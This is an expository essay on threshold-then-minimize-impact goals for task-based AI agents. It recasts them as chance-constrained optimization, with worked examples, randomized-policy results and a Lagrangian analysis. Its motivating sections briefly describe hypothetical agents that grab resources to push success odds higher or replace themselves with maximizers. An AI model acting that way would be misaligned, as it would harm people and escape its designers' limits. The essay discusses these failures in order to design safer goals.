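# Threshold-then-minimize-impact goals as chance-constrained optimization

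## What are the two goals, and when do they choose the same plan?

Under a threshold-then-minimize-impact goal, an AI agent must first make its task likely enough to succeed, then disturb the rest of the world as little as possible. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, worry that an agent with even a trivial task might do enormous damage to make success slightly more certain. The two-part goal is one attempt to prevent this by giving the agent a reason to stop once success is likely enough.

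Operations research, the mathematics of planning with limited resources, has long studied a very similar problem. Chance-constrained optimization minimizes a quantity such as cost among plans that meet a requirement with at least a stated probability. If that quantity is expected impact, the agent's goal becomes minimizing expected impact subject to a success probability of at least p. This restatement would be useful because nearly seventy years of theory could then be applied to the agent's goal. The original goal and the restatement choose the same plan whenever some plan reaches the threshold p, but they do not rank all plans alike, and neither looks much like the single utility function that textbook agents maximize.

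### Why a goal needs a stopping point

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, describes a task-based agent as an artificial general intelligence that carries out short-term goals its users give it, rather than making its own long-range plans. The usual example in this literature is an order to paint cars pink. The agent should paint the cars and then stop, rather than turn everything within its reach into pink cars.

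A utility function that is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise can still lead an agent to use far more resources than one pink car needs. A second pink car adds no utility in itself, but Arbital's *Mild optimization*, a page in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, explains that the agent is never entirely sure that a car is pink. It can therefore always gain a little expected utility by making success more likely, for example by choosing a plan that works with probability 0.9999 over one that works with probability 0.999. According to the page, if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe. And if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, that plan maximizes expected utility.

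Under the page's next, weaker proposal, the agent may carry out any policy whose expected utility is at least 0.95. With a 0-or-1 utility, this means a success probability of at least 0.95, which an ordinary paint job may well reach. The agent may now behave mildly, but nothing makes it do so, because a plan with success probability 0.99999999 also qualifies. An agent able to modify itself could even replace itself with a maximizer, since a maximizer would get the car painted with more than the required probability.

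*Defining a limited satisficer* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the intuitive picture of a satisficer as an agent that makes the minimum effort to reach its goal and does not disrupt the outside world more than it has to. One reader's comment under that post objects to a bare threshold because, if "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" both count as acceptable, the agent may choose whichever its search finds first.

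So in the second step, the agent should choose the acceptable policy with the smallest side effects. Arbital's companion page *Low impact* illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose brooms multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. A low-impact agent would try to fill the cauldron with a minimal footprint, so it would avoid creating a self-replicating army of brooms.

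Both goals depend on a way to measure impact, but *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, finds serious problems in even defining the notion, let alone implementing it. The pink car shows one of them. The owner should notice the new color and enjoy it, so the measure must not count those effects as damage. Yet, as *Low impact* points out, the designer cannot exempt everything that follows from the paint, because the agent might have used paint made of replicating nanomachines. We can still compare the two goals without solving this problem, because both use the same impact measure and any flaw in it affects both.

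### The two goals in symbols

A *policy* π specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. A policy is randomized if it uses chance, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between two actions, and deterministic otherwise. The *menu* Π is the set of policies available in a decision problem. A policy's *success probability* P(π) is the chance that it completes the task, and its *expected impact* I(π) is its average side effect on the world, where lower is better.

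A *lexicographic order* compares things by one criterion and consults a second only when the first is exactly tied, as a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters agree. Applied directly to P and I, such an order would bring back the original problem. Two plans rarely have exactly the same success probability, so the agent would go on pushing P upward and impact would hardly ever count. The remedy is to stop counting P above the threshold. Under the *capped lexicographic goal*, the agent ranks policies first by the smaller of P and p, and breaks ties by lower expected impact. Policy π is better than π′ when either

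- min(P(π), p) > min(P(π′), p), or
- min(P(π), p) = min(P(π′), p) and I(π) < I(π′).

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines the same order for any number of objectives. The user sets a threshold for every objective except the last, clips each value at its threshold, and compares the clipped values in order of importance. The agent's goal is the two-objective case, with success first and low impact second. Tercan and Prabhu find such goals appealing partly because they are easy to write down, whereas a weighted sum would force the designer to put quantities like money, time and carbon emissions on one scale.

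*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which sets out axioms for lexicographic goals, warns that these goals suit only settings where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be uncommon in practice. The cap removes part of this difficulty, since the agent will give up any success probability above p for a small reduction in impact. Below p the priority is still strict, so the agent accepts any increase in impact for the smallest gain in P.

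The *chance-constrained goal* treats the threshold as a condition of entry:

minimize I(π) over all π in Π, subject to P(π) ≥ p.

A commenter on Armstrong's post also uses this form, minimizing n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀, where u measures how desirable a solution is and n measures its effort and harmful side effects. If u is the probability of success and n is the expected impact, this is the chance-constrained goal, except that the inequality is strict.

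### Four plans

Suppose the agent has four ways to handle the pink car and the threshold is p = 0.95. The numbers are invented, and the units of impact are arbitrary.

| Plan | Success probability P | Capped value min(P, 0.95) | Expected impact I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 10 |
| C | 0.999 | 0.95 | 105 |

For example, A might be a single quick coat of paint, B careful preparation and two coats, and C all of B plus a guarded warehouse of spare pink cars.

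An agent that maximizes the 0-or-1 utility picks C, accepting 95 more units of impact than B to gain 1.9 percentage points of probability. A lexicographic agent without the cap does the same. An agent that only minimizes impact does nothing. The rule "accept anything above 0.95" by itself allows both B and C and gives no way to choose between them.

Under the capped lexicographic goal, B and C tie at 0.95 on the first criterion, ahead of A at 0.90 and doing nothing at 0. The agent breaks the tie by impact and picks B, which has an impact of 10 against C's 105. Under the chance-constrained goal, only B and C meet the condition, and B has the lower impact. Both goals therefore lead to B, at least as long as the agent isn't allowed to choose between plans at random.

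The agreement does not depend on these numbers. Let F be the set of policies in the menu with P(π) ≥ p, and suppose F is not empty. Every policy in F has a capped value of exactly p, and every policy outside F has a capped value below p. The capped lexicographic goal therefore ranks every policy in F above every policy outside it, and lower expected impact breaks the ties within F. The best policies are the members of F with the lowest expected impact, which are by definition the solutions of the chance-constrained problem.

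The proof doesn't depend on how P and I are calculated, so it covers both deterministic and randomized menus, and any impact measure. If the menu is infinite, F may have no member with the lowest impact, because the impacts can approach a lower limit that no policy in F reaches. Neither goal then has a best policy, so the two goals still don't choose different policies.

Tercan and Prabhu make the same observation for longer lists of objectives. When a policy can meet all the thresholds at once, their order of importance doesn't affect the optimum, and one can solve the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP models step-by-step decisions with one quantity to optimize and limits on the expected totals of others. When no policy can meet all the thresholds, Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the constraints one at a time, most important first, until the problem has no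 solution. For K objectives, this means solving on the order of K constrained problems. With a single threshold on success, one only needs to check whether any policy reaches p.

The two goals choose the same plan here, but they may rank the others differently. The capped goal also ranks C above A, and A above doing nothing. The chance-constrained goal rules out both A and doing nothing, and doesn't rank one above the other. This difference is harmless as long as some policy reaches p, but it matters a good deal when none does.

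### Fixed and relative thresholds

Both goals take p as a fixed number, but it could instead be set relative to the best attainable result. Tercan and Prabhu call this relative form a slack ("at most 20% slower than the fastest I could") and contrast it with an absolute threshold ("I need to get there in 30 minutes"). *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a competent agent as one whose failure rate is bounded relative to an optimal agent.

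A relative bar has the advantage that some policy always clears it, provided a best policy exists. It also has an odd side effect: a plan the agent never carries out can raise the impact of the plan it chooses. Suppose the agent must reach at least 91% of the best available success probability and then minimize impact. Without C, the best of the four plans' success probabilities is 0.98, so the bar is about 0.892 and the agent picks A. With C available, the bar rises to about 0.909, so A fails and the agent picks B, which has a higher impact. A fixed p avoids this because whether a plan clears the bar depends on that plan alone.

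Someone still has to set p. Armstrong notes that people usually pick a threshold after looking at how hard the problem is, and he hopes to automate that step as well. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues for judging agents' task performance by satisficing thresholds, and expects those thresholds to change as people learn what the agents can do. The agreement proof still holds after such changes as long as both goals use the same p when they choose a plan.

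### Where the two halves come from

The idea of a good-enough outcome goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the all-knowing maximizer of economic theory with a chooser who has limited information and computing power. One of his simplifications was a pay-off that is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon foresaw the objection that any rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

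A year later, Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines it as going through the options until one meets or exceeds a preset aspiration level. It also describes hybrids in machine learning that optimize one measure and satisfice the rest, such as a classifier tuned for accuracy with minimum standards for false positives, coverage and running time. The chance-constrained goal is a hybrid of this type because it satisfices the probability of success and minimizes impact.

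Simon's procedure in the 1955 paper has the chooser look for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. An agent following that rule would reject all four plans, since even C fails once in a thousand tries. A threshold on probability relaxes only this requirement.

Simon's image of a search that stops also fits the second step. The commenter under Armstrong's post calls a satisficer "well-behaved" if it examines options in rising order of effort and side effects. To get the right light in a room, it would examine adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the sun. Applied to the four plans, this search goes from doing nothing to A to B, and stops there without reaching C. The first acceptable option in that order is also the acceptable option with the least impact, so satisficing and constrained minimization choose the same plan. The commenter concedes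 that a perfectly ordered search would lose the computational ease that makes satisficing attractive, so they would accept an order that only generally rises, which makes the match approximate.

The probabilistic half comes from *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) recounts how this work led to chance constraints. Standard Oil of New Jersey was committed to supplying all demand. The analysts first modeled the problem as a game against nature, but the solution treated the weather as a malevolent opponent who knew the company's plans. Also, no plan could have covered every possible winter, and the company had already run short several times. So the analysts rewrote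 the commitment as a rule that should hold almost all the time. Their method selects a decision rule, a function from what the planner has observed to what the planner does, that optimizes an expected value while the stated conditions hold with at least a set probability. Such a rule is a policy in the sense used here. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presents the method in general form.

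Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, distinguished three objectives: the best expected value (the E-model), the least variance (the V-model), and the highest probability of reaching a target (the P-model). They offered the P-model as a way to study Simon's satisficing, and Jaillet, Jena and colleagues, in *Satisficing Models under Uncertainty*, credit them with the first mathematical version of the idea. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explain that many different decision rules can be optimal because the planner gains nothing by exceeding the target.

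The P-model planner is in effect the first pink-car agent, proposed some fifty years earlier. It maximizes the probability of a first pink car and places no value on a second, so it would choose C from the four plans. Simon's threshold applies to the outcome, and the planner still maximizes the probability of reaching it. The chance-constrained goal puts that probability in the constraint instead, so the objective can be to minimize impact. Jaillet and colleagues also consider maximizing a satisficing measure within a cost budget. If impact is the cost and success probability is the measure, a budget of 10 units would select B and a budget of 5 would select A. The threshold-then-minimize-impact proposal puts the task first, whereas this arrangement puts restraint first, which is closer to the safety guardrail that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* suggests as a primary objective.

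AI planners adopted probability thresholds in the 1990s. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes BURIDAN, a program that stops as soon as it finds a plan whose chance of success meets a threshold set by the user. In the paper's example, a robot must pick up a block, and the threshold is 0.9. The gripper is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95% of the time and a wet one 50%, so reaching for the block without drying the gripper works with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. This is below the threshold, so the program keeps searching. It then adds a drying step that works 80% of the time, which raises the chance of a dry gripper to 0.94 and the chance of success to 0.923, and it accepts the plan.

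BURIDAN corresponds to the second pink-car agent, which has only the 0.95 rule and no preference among the plans that satisfy it. This hardly matters for a robot arm with two available actions, but it starts to matter when the options include plans like C.

Goldman and Boddy (2013) independently proposed the same kind of criterion in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, a 1994 conference paper that went online in 2013. Their planner looks for a plan that achieves the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, where the user chooses ε. They grant that maximizing expected utility is the ideal, but note that engineers of risky systems often find it infeasible or undesirable to write down a utility model, and specify a maximum failure rate instead. Designers of limited AI agents are in much the same position, since nobody knows how to assign a utility to every possible side effect.

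### Why success is easy to constrain

A limit on the probability of success can be written as a limit on an expected value. Let S equal 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under policy π, the expected value of S is 1 × P(π) + 0 × (1 − P(π)) = P(π), so the condition P(π) ≥ p is a lower bound on the expected value of S. Charnes and colleagues obtain the P-model from their general problem in the same way, by choosing an objective function that equals 1 when the event in question occurs and 0 otherwise.

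The same device works for decisions made step by step. If the agent gets one point at the step where it completes the task and none at any other step, with no discounting, its expected total is P(π). If the impact measure also adds up over steps, expected impact is an expected total too, and the chance-constrained goal is a CMDP with a single constraint.

A fair coin toss between A and B succeeds with probability 0.94, the average of 0.90 and 0.98. The variance of impact doesn't average this way, because an outcome's score depends on the policy's own average impact, so the same outcome can score differently under different policies. For example, a policy that always causes 0 units of impact has zero variance, and so does one that always causes 10, but a fair coin toss between the two has a variance of 25.

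The cap has an effect only if it applies to P itself, after the averaging, whereas an ordinary utility function assigns a number to each outcome before the averaging. Suppose a designer tries to build the cap into the outcome scores by giving a success min(1, 0.95) = 0.95 points instead of 1. The expected score is then 0.95 × P(π), which is 0.855 for A, 0.931 for B and about 0.949 for C. Plan C again ranks highest, because capping the outcome scores only rescales P. This is another way to see why an agent with a utility that one car can satisfy still seeks a higher probability of success.

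This leaves two questions about the restated goal. The first is whether it keeps the designers' intent. Arbital warns that a low-impact agent might try as hard as it can to push its impact toward zero, when its designers wanted it to get the impact fairly low and then stop. The chance-constrained agent has a threshold at which success is good enough, but no such threshold for impact. The second question is whether any single real-valued utility can rank policies as this goal does.

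## Why does the best policy often have to randomize?

Plan B is the best of the four plans only if the agent has to commit to one of them. Suppose it may instead leave the choice to chance, playing A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. Its success probability is then

P = 3/8 × 0.90 + 5/8 × 0.98 = 0.3375 + 0.6125 = 0.95,

and its expected impact is

I = 3/8 × 2 + 5/8 × 10 = 0.75 + 6.25 = 7.

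B exceeds the threshold by three percentage points. Mixing in some of A brings it down to exactly the threshold and lowers the impact by three units, so the mixture ranks above B under both goals.

Randomizing doesn't always help. If the threshold were 0.98, B would meet it exactly, and every mixture that reached 0.98 would have a higher impact than B.

### The lower edge of the menu

We can draw each plan as a point, with P on the horizontal axis and I on the vertical. The mixtures of two plans lie on the straight line between them, and the mixtures of all four plans fill a four-sided region with the plans at its corners. The agent wants the lowest point of this region that is on or to the right of the line P = 0.95.

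That point is on the region's lower edge, which runs from doing nothing to A, then to B, then to C. The edge gets steeper at each plan. Up to A, impact rises by about 2.2 per unit of success probability (2/0.9). The slope is 100 between A and B (8/0.08) and 5,000 between B and C (95/0.019). The line P = 0.95 crosses the edge between A and B, where the impact is 2 + 100 × 0.05 = 7, so the problem's Lagrange multiplier is 100. Mixing other pairs of plans can also reach 0.95, but with higher impact: about 9.7 for doing nothing and B, and about 54 for A and C.

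In *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) explain the same geometry with a driver who wants a low-cost route and accepts at most a 1% chance of failure. Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while path B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. If the driver has to pick one path, only A meets the limit. Tossing a fair coin once before setting out, and then keeping to the chosen path, lowers the expected cost to 15 with a failure rate of exactly 1%. Ono and colleagues prove that, in general, the reduction in expected cost from randomizing equals the duality gap of the problem without randomizing.

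Flipping a coin helps the driver only because the limit on failure applies to an average, which the driver can adjust by changing the odds. Without that limit, the driver would gain nothing from randomizing. Rock-paper-scissors players randomize for a different reason: an opponent who can react will beat a predictable player. Even though the driver has no such opponent, the driver strictly prefers the mixture to either of the options being mixed, which an expected-utility maximizer never does.

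Ono and colleagues also tried the method on two larger problems. In the table, the safer plan is always the best single plan, because the riskier one breaks the limit.

| Problem and risk limit | Safer plan (risk, cost) | Riskier plan (risk, cost) | Chance of playing the safer plan | Expected cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paths, 1% | 0.5%, 20 | 1.5%, 10 | 50% | 15 |
| Route around obstacles, 2% | 0.64%, 130.8 | 2.28%, 98.7 | 17.0% | 104.2 |
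| Mars landing, 0.1% | 0.016%, 645.49 | 0.574%, 641.02 | 84.9% | about 644.8 |

In the Mars problem, a lander corrects its predicted landing point in three stages, each with some error. The goal is to minimize the expected distance that a rover must then drive to reach two science targets. The terrain is that of a real site, East Margaritifer. The best single plan uses less than a sixth of the permitted risk, but mixing it with a riskier plan reduces the expected driving distance by only about 0.1%, because the riskier plan's distance is hardly any shorter. In the obstacle problem, mixing reduces the objective by about 20%.

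Another test suggests that large gains from randomizing are not typical. Ono and colleagues placed four square obstacles at random in each of 200 planning problems. The mixture achieved a strictly lower objective value than the best single plan in 37 problems, often only marginally, and matched it in the other 163. Randomizing helps when the available plans leave a wide gap near the threshold, as the four plans do between 0.90 and 0.98.

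### When the best odds depend on the start

For decisions made step by step, the best odds for randomizing between actions can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows this with an example with two states, left and right. The agent can stay or move right when it is in the left state, but it can only stay when it is in the right state. In the simplest version, only the first step counts.

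The agent maximizes the expected value of a main reward while keeping the expected value of a second reward at or above 0. Staying on the left earns 0 on both rewards, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the second.

Let β be the probability of starting on the left, and let q be the probability that an agent on the left stays there. The two expected rewards are

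- main reward: β(1 − q) + (1 − β) = 1 − βq
- second reward: −β(1 − q) + (1 − β), which is at least 0 when q ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

The main reward falls as q rises, so the agent should choose the smallest q that the constraint allows. If β is at most 1/2, the smallest allowed q is 0, and the agent always moves. If β is above 1/2, the smallest allowed q is (2β − 1)/β, which is 1/3 for β = 0.6, 3/4 for β = 0.8 and 1 for β = 1.

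So an agent that was certain to start on the left must stay there, whereas one that had a 40% chance of starting on the right should move two times in three when it finds itself on the left. Both have the same options and rewards, and differ only in where else they might have started. That matters because the constraint averages over all possible starts, so a surplus from the right can make up for a shortfall on the left. A painting agent could similarly accept a lower chance of success on difficult cars because the easy ones raise its average success above p. This never happens in a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a CMDP without the limits, because a single deterministic policy is best for every starting distribution.

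Requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the main reward here. For β = 0.6, the best randomized policy earns a main reward of 0.8, while the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint, always staying, earns 0.4. As β falls toward 1/2, the randomized policy's reward approaches 1, the maximum for any policy, while always staying earns about 1/2, the minimum.

### A linear program for the odds

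Comparing policies one by one soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are about 10³⁰ deterministic policies, not counting mixtures. Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Szepesvári credits for much of the theory, avoids this comparison by solving for the policy's *occupancy measure*, the expected frequency x(s, a) with which the agent is in state s and takes action a.

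Take a task that ends after a fixed number of steps, and let the state include the time. The agent then visits each state at most once, so x(s, a) is simply the probability that it reaches s and takes a there. Let i(s, a) be the expected impact of that action and g(s, a) the probability that it completes the task at that step. Expected impact is the sum of i(s, a)x(s, a) over all pairs, and success probability is the sum of g(s, a)x(s, a). Both are linear in x, and the chance-constrained goal becomes a linear program:

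minimize Σ i(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

- Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ T(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′)
- Σ g(s, a) x(s, a) ≥ p
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and T(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first condition requires the agent to act in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. If later steps count for less, a discount factor multiplies the arrivals.

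To turn a solution x into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_b x(s, b). This policy may randomize, but it is *stationary*, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The agent needs no memory beyond that state, because Szepesvári proves that for every policy, including one that uses the whole history, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected totals.

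That convenience depends on imposing the constraint only once, at the start. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent can reach. In the paper's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third, where it can earn a reward by incurring a cost. The limit forbids any future cost from the first starting state but allows it from the second. A stationary policy must act the same way in the third state wherever the agent started, so it must always give up the reward. A policy that takes the starting state into account can earn the reward when the agent starts in the second state, which happens half the time.

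The four plans form a linear program with one state and four actions. Let x₀ be the probability of doing nothing, and let x_A, x_B and x_C be the probabilities of choosing plans A, B and C. The agent minimizes 2x_A + 10x_B + 105x_C subject to 0.90x_A + 0.98x_B + 0.999x_C ≥ 0.95 and x₀ + x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, with no negative probabilities. The solution is x_A = 3/8 and x_B = 5/8. The randomized version of the agent's problem is computationally easy, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time and computers routinely solve much larger ones.

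### One constraint needs only one coin

The solution used two of the four plans, and no single-threshold problem of this kind needs more than two. If a linear program like this one has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region its conditions allow. At a corner, the number of nonzero unknowns is at most the number of conditions, not counting the requirement that no unknown be negative. There is one balance condition for each state, plus the threshold. Every state the agent can reach has at least one nonzero unknown, since the agent must do something there. That leaves at most one extra nonzero unknown, so the agent needs to randomize between two actions in at most one state.

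*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives this counting argument for N constraints, which require at most N random decisions. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens a related bound by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum, and counting duplicates among them once. If the policy with the least impact succeeds with probability above p, the threshold doesn't bind and one deterministic policy is enough.

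The agent can also toss its coin at the start, as the driver does, and then follow one of two deterministic policies. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) shows that an optimal mixture for K constraints needs at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With one constraint, the two policies therefore differ in only one state.

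If the agent tosses its coin once at the start instead of at every visit to a state, the coin may need different odds. Suppose the agent can stop or retry in some state, and retrying leads back to the same state half the time and otherwise ends the task. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every visit stops 2/3 times and retries 2/3 times on average. A policy that always stops visits the state once, while one that always retries visits it twice on average. To get the same averages with a single toss at the start, the agent must choose the stopping policy with probability 2/3 and the retrying policy with probability 1/3. The formula from Denardo and colleagues divides each action's probability at the state by the expected number of visits when the agent always takes that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent can visit the state only once, the odds stay the same.

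### Objections to the coin

Randomizing raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. An owner whose car was badly painted might ask why the agent used one coat rather than two, and a coin flip is a poor answer. Szepesvári makes this point about websites that randomize what each customer sees, and about self-driving cars. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would let an investigator reproduce the choice, but they wouldn't supply a reason for it. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, likewise note that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability.

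After the coin toss, the agent may also be left with a plan that misses the threshold. With probability 3/8 it carries out A, which succeeds only 90% of the time. Ono and colleagues concede that the lander may be breaking its risk limit from the viewpoint of someone who knows the result of the toss before the landing, though the limit still holds for someone who doesn't. They find the mixture more natural for a fleet. If 999 of 1,000 landers should arrive safely on average, the planner can send 849 to one site and 151 to the other without tossing a coin.

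An agent with many cars to paint could do the same by using A on three of every eight cars and B on the other five. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves more generally that, for long-run averages with one constraint, a deterministic policy that rotates between actions is also optimal. This doesn't help an agent with only one car, which can't alternate between A and B.

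Randomness in the environment can also replace a coin flip. Suppose the car is equally likely to be any of 100 models, and A and B work equally well on all of them. The agent could use B for 63 models and A for the other 37. Its success probability is then 0.63 × 0.98 + 0.37 × 0.90 = 0.9504, and its expected impact is 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 2 = 7.04, almost as low as the mixture's 7. The difference shrinks as the possible situations become more numerous and each becomes less likely. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that it vanishes when no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any transition. For every policy, there is then a deterministic one with the same expected totals.

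These substitutes make the policy reproducible, since the same model always gets the same treatment, but they do less for accountability. The owners of the 37 models still get the 90% plan, and the agent has no better reason for choosing those models than if it had flipped a coin. A deterministic rule is easier to defend if the models differ in a relevant way, for instance if a second coat makes more difference on some than on others.

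### The price of ruling out chance

When the situations do differ, finding the best deterministic policy can be very hard. Suppose a second coat adds to both overall success and overall impact, by amounts that depend on the model. The agent must choose which models get a second coat so that it reaches the threshold with the least total impact. This is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit without cutting any item into pieces. A randomized policy can in effect cut an item by giving one model a second coat only some of the time. It can therefore take the models in order of impact per unit of success, lowest first, until it meets the threshold.

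The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Feinberg (2000) showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* that finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints is also NP-hard. The proof uses another classic hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip through a network of one-way roads visits every town exactly once.

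In Szepesvári's short version of the argument, each town is a state, and each road out of it is an action. The agent earns 1 point whenever it leaves its home town, and each step multiplies the value of later points by 1/2. A deterministic policy always takes the same road out of a given town, so either it never returns home and earns 1 point in all, or it returns every m steps and earns 1/(1 − (1/2)ᵐ). With N towns, a total of exactly 1/(1 − (1/2)ᴺ) means that the agent returns home every N steps. It can't have repeated a town on the way, or it would have looped forever without returning home, so its route is a Hamiltonian cycle. A deterministic policy can therefore satisfy two constraints, one requiring at least this total and the other at most this total, only if the network has such a cycle.

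Randomizing makes the puzzle easy because the agent can hit the required total even when the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. With four towns, that total is 16/15. A three-step loop earns 8/7, and a route that never returns earns 1. If both exist, taking the loop with probability 7/15 and the other route with probability 8/15 gives an expected total of 8/15 + 8/15 = 16/15.

The puzzle needs two constraints, but the chance-constrained goal has only one. Checking whether any deterministic policy reaches p is easy, because the agent can ignore impact, maximize P as in an ordinary MDP, and compare the result with p. Finding the lowest-impact deterministic policy that reaches p is still NP-hard. McMahan (2025) makes the same distinction in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where finding the best deterministic policy is hard with one constraint, and finding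 even a feasible one is hard with two or more.

Approximate answers are easier to compute. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gave an efficient method for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies under a single constraint. The 2025 paper extends this to several constraints, including chance constraints and mixtures of different types. For the agent's problem, its algorithm finds a policy that succeeds with probability at least p − ε, where the user chooses ε, and has no more impact than the best deterministic policy that reaches p. A designer who needs a success probability of at least 0.95 could set the threshold at 0.951 and ε at 0.001. If any deterministic policy reaches 0.951, the algorithm's policy would then reach 0.95 with no more impact than the best of them.

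At each step, the algorithm's policy chooses an action and assigns every possible next state an allowance for expected failure. The average of these allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the current allowance. The number of possible allowances can be enormous, so McMahan rounds them to multiples of a small unit, and the accumulated rounding errors account for ε. For one constraint, the bound on running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, the seventh power of the number of steps and the cube of 1/ε. The guarantee also requires the number of constraints to stay fixed. If it grows quickly enough with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that comes within ε of satisfying them all is NP-hard.

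Randomness also helps an agent that learns by trial and error to try new actions. Montenegro and colleagues therefore train a policy with random noise added and switch the noise off before deployment. They prove that the result converges to the best deterministic policy under several assumptions, including, roughly, that training can't get stuck at a policy much worse than the best. They contrast this with a 2025 method by Rozada and colleagues that learns a deterministic policy directly and relies on the environment for variety. The bound on the number of samples for that method grows with the eighteenth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 262,144.

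## Can a Lagrange multiplier turn the constraint into a utility function?

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the requirement that the success probability be at least p with an adjustment to the agent's impact score. The adjustment adds λ units of impact for each unit of probability below p and subtracts impact at the same rate for any probability above p. With the right λ, an agent might meet the threshold by maximizing an ordinary utility. For the four plans the right λ is 100, and it correctly gives the lowest possible expected impact, 7. But an agent that maximizes the resulting utility has no reason to choose the policy that achieves this.

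### From a constraint to a price

The Lagrangian of the agent's problem is

L(π, λ) = I(π) − λ(P(π) − p), with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then sets λ to make L as large as possible. If the policy misses the threshold, the opponent can raise λ, and with it L, without limit. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the opponent does best with λ = 0, which leaves L = I(π). If the policy meets the threshold exactly, L = I(π) whatever λ is. So minimizing this worst-case L is the same as minimizing impact among the policies that reach p:

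min over π of (max over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)).

The *dual problem* reverses the order. The opponent sets λ first, and the agent then chooses the best policy in response:

max over λ ≥ 0 of q(λ), where q(λ) = min over π of L(π, λ).

q(λ) cannot exceed the optimum. The optimal policy π* reaches the threshold, so λ(P(π*) − p) is at least zero and L(π*, λ) is at most I(π*). Each λ therefore gives a lower bound on the impact the agent needs, and the dual problem is to find the highest such bound.

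Once λ is fixed, λp is a constant, so minimizing L is the same as maximizing λP(π) − I(π). This is the expected value of a utility function on outcomes that adds λ for success and subtracts the impact. The approach is attractive because the constrained agent would become an expected-utility maximizer, and its step-by-step decisions would form an ordinary MDP.

For the four plans and p = 0.95, the Lagrangian gives one straight line per plan:

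| Plan | L at price λ | Prices at which this plan has the lowest L |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.95λ | up to 2.2 |
| A | 2 + 0.05λ | 2.2 to 100 |
| B | 10 − 0.03λ | 100 to 5,000 |
| C | 105 − 0.049λ | 5,000 and above |

At each λ, q(λ) equals the value of the lowest line. It rises while the agent's best response misses the threshold and falls once the best response is B. It peaks at λ* = 100, where A gives 2 + 5 = 7 and B gives 10 − 3 = 7.

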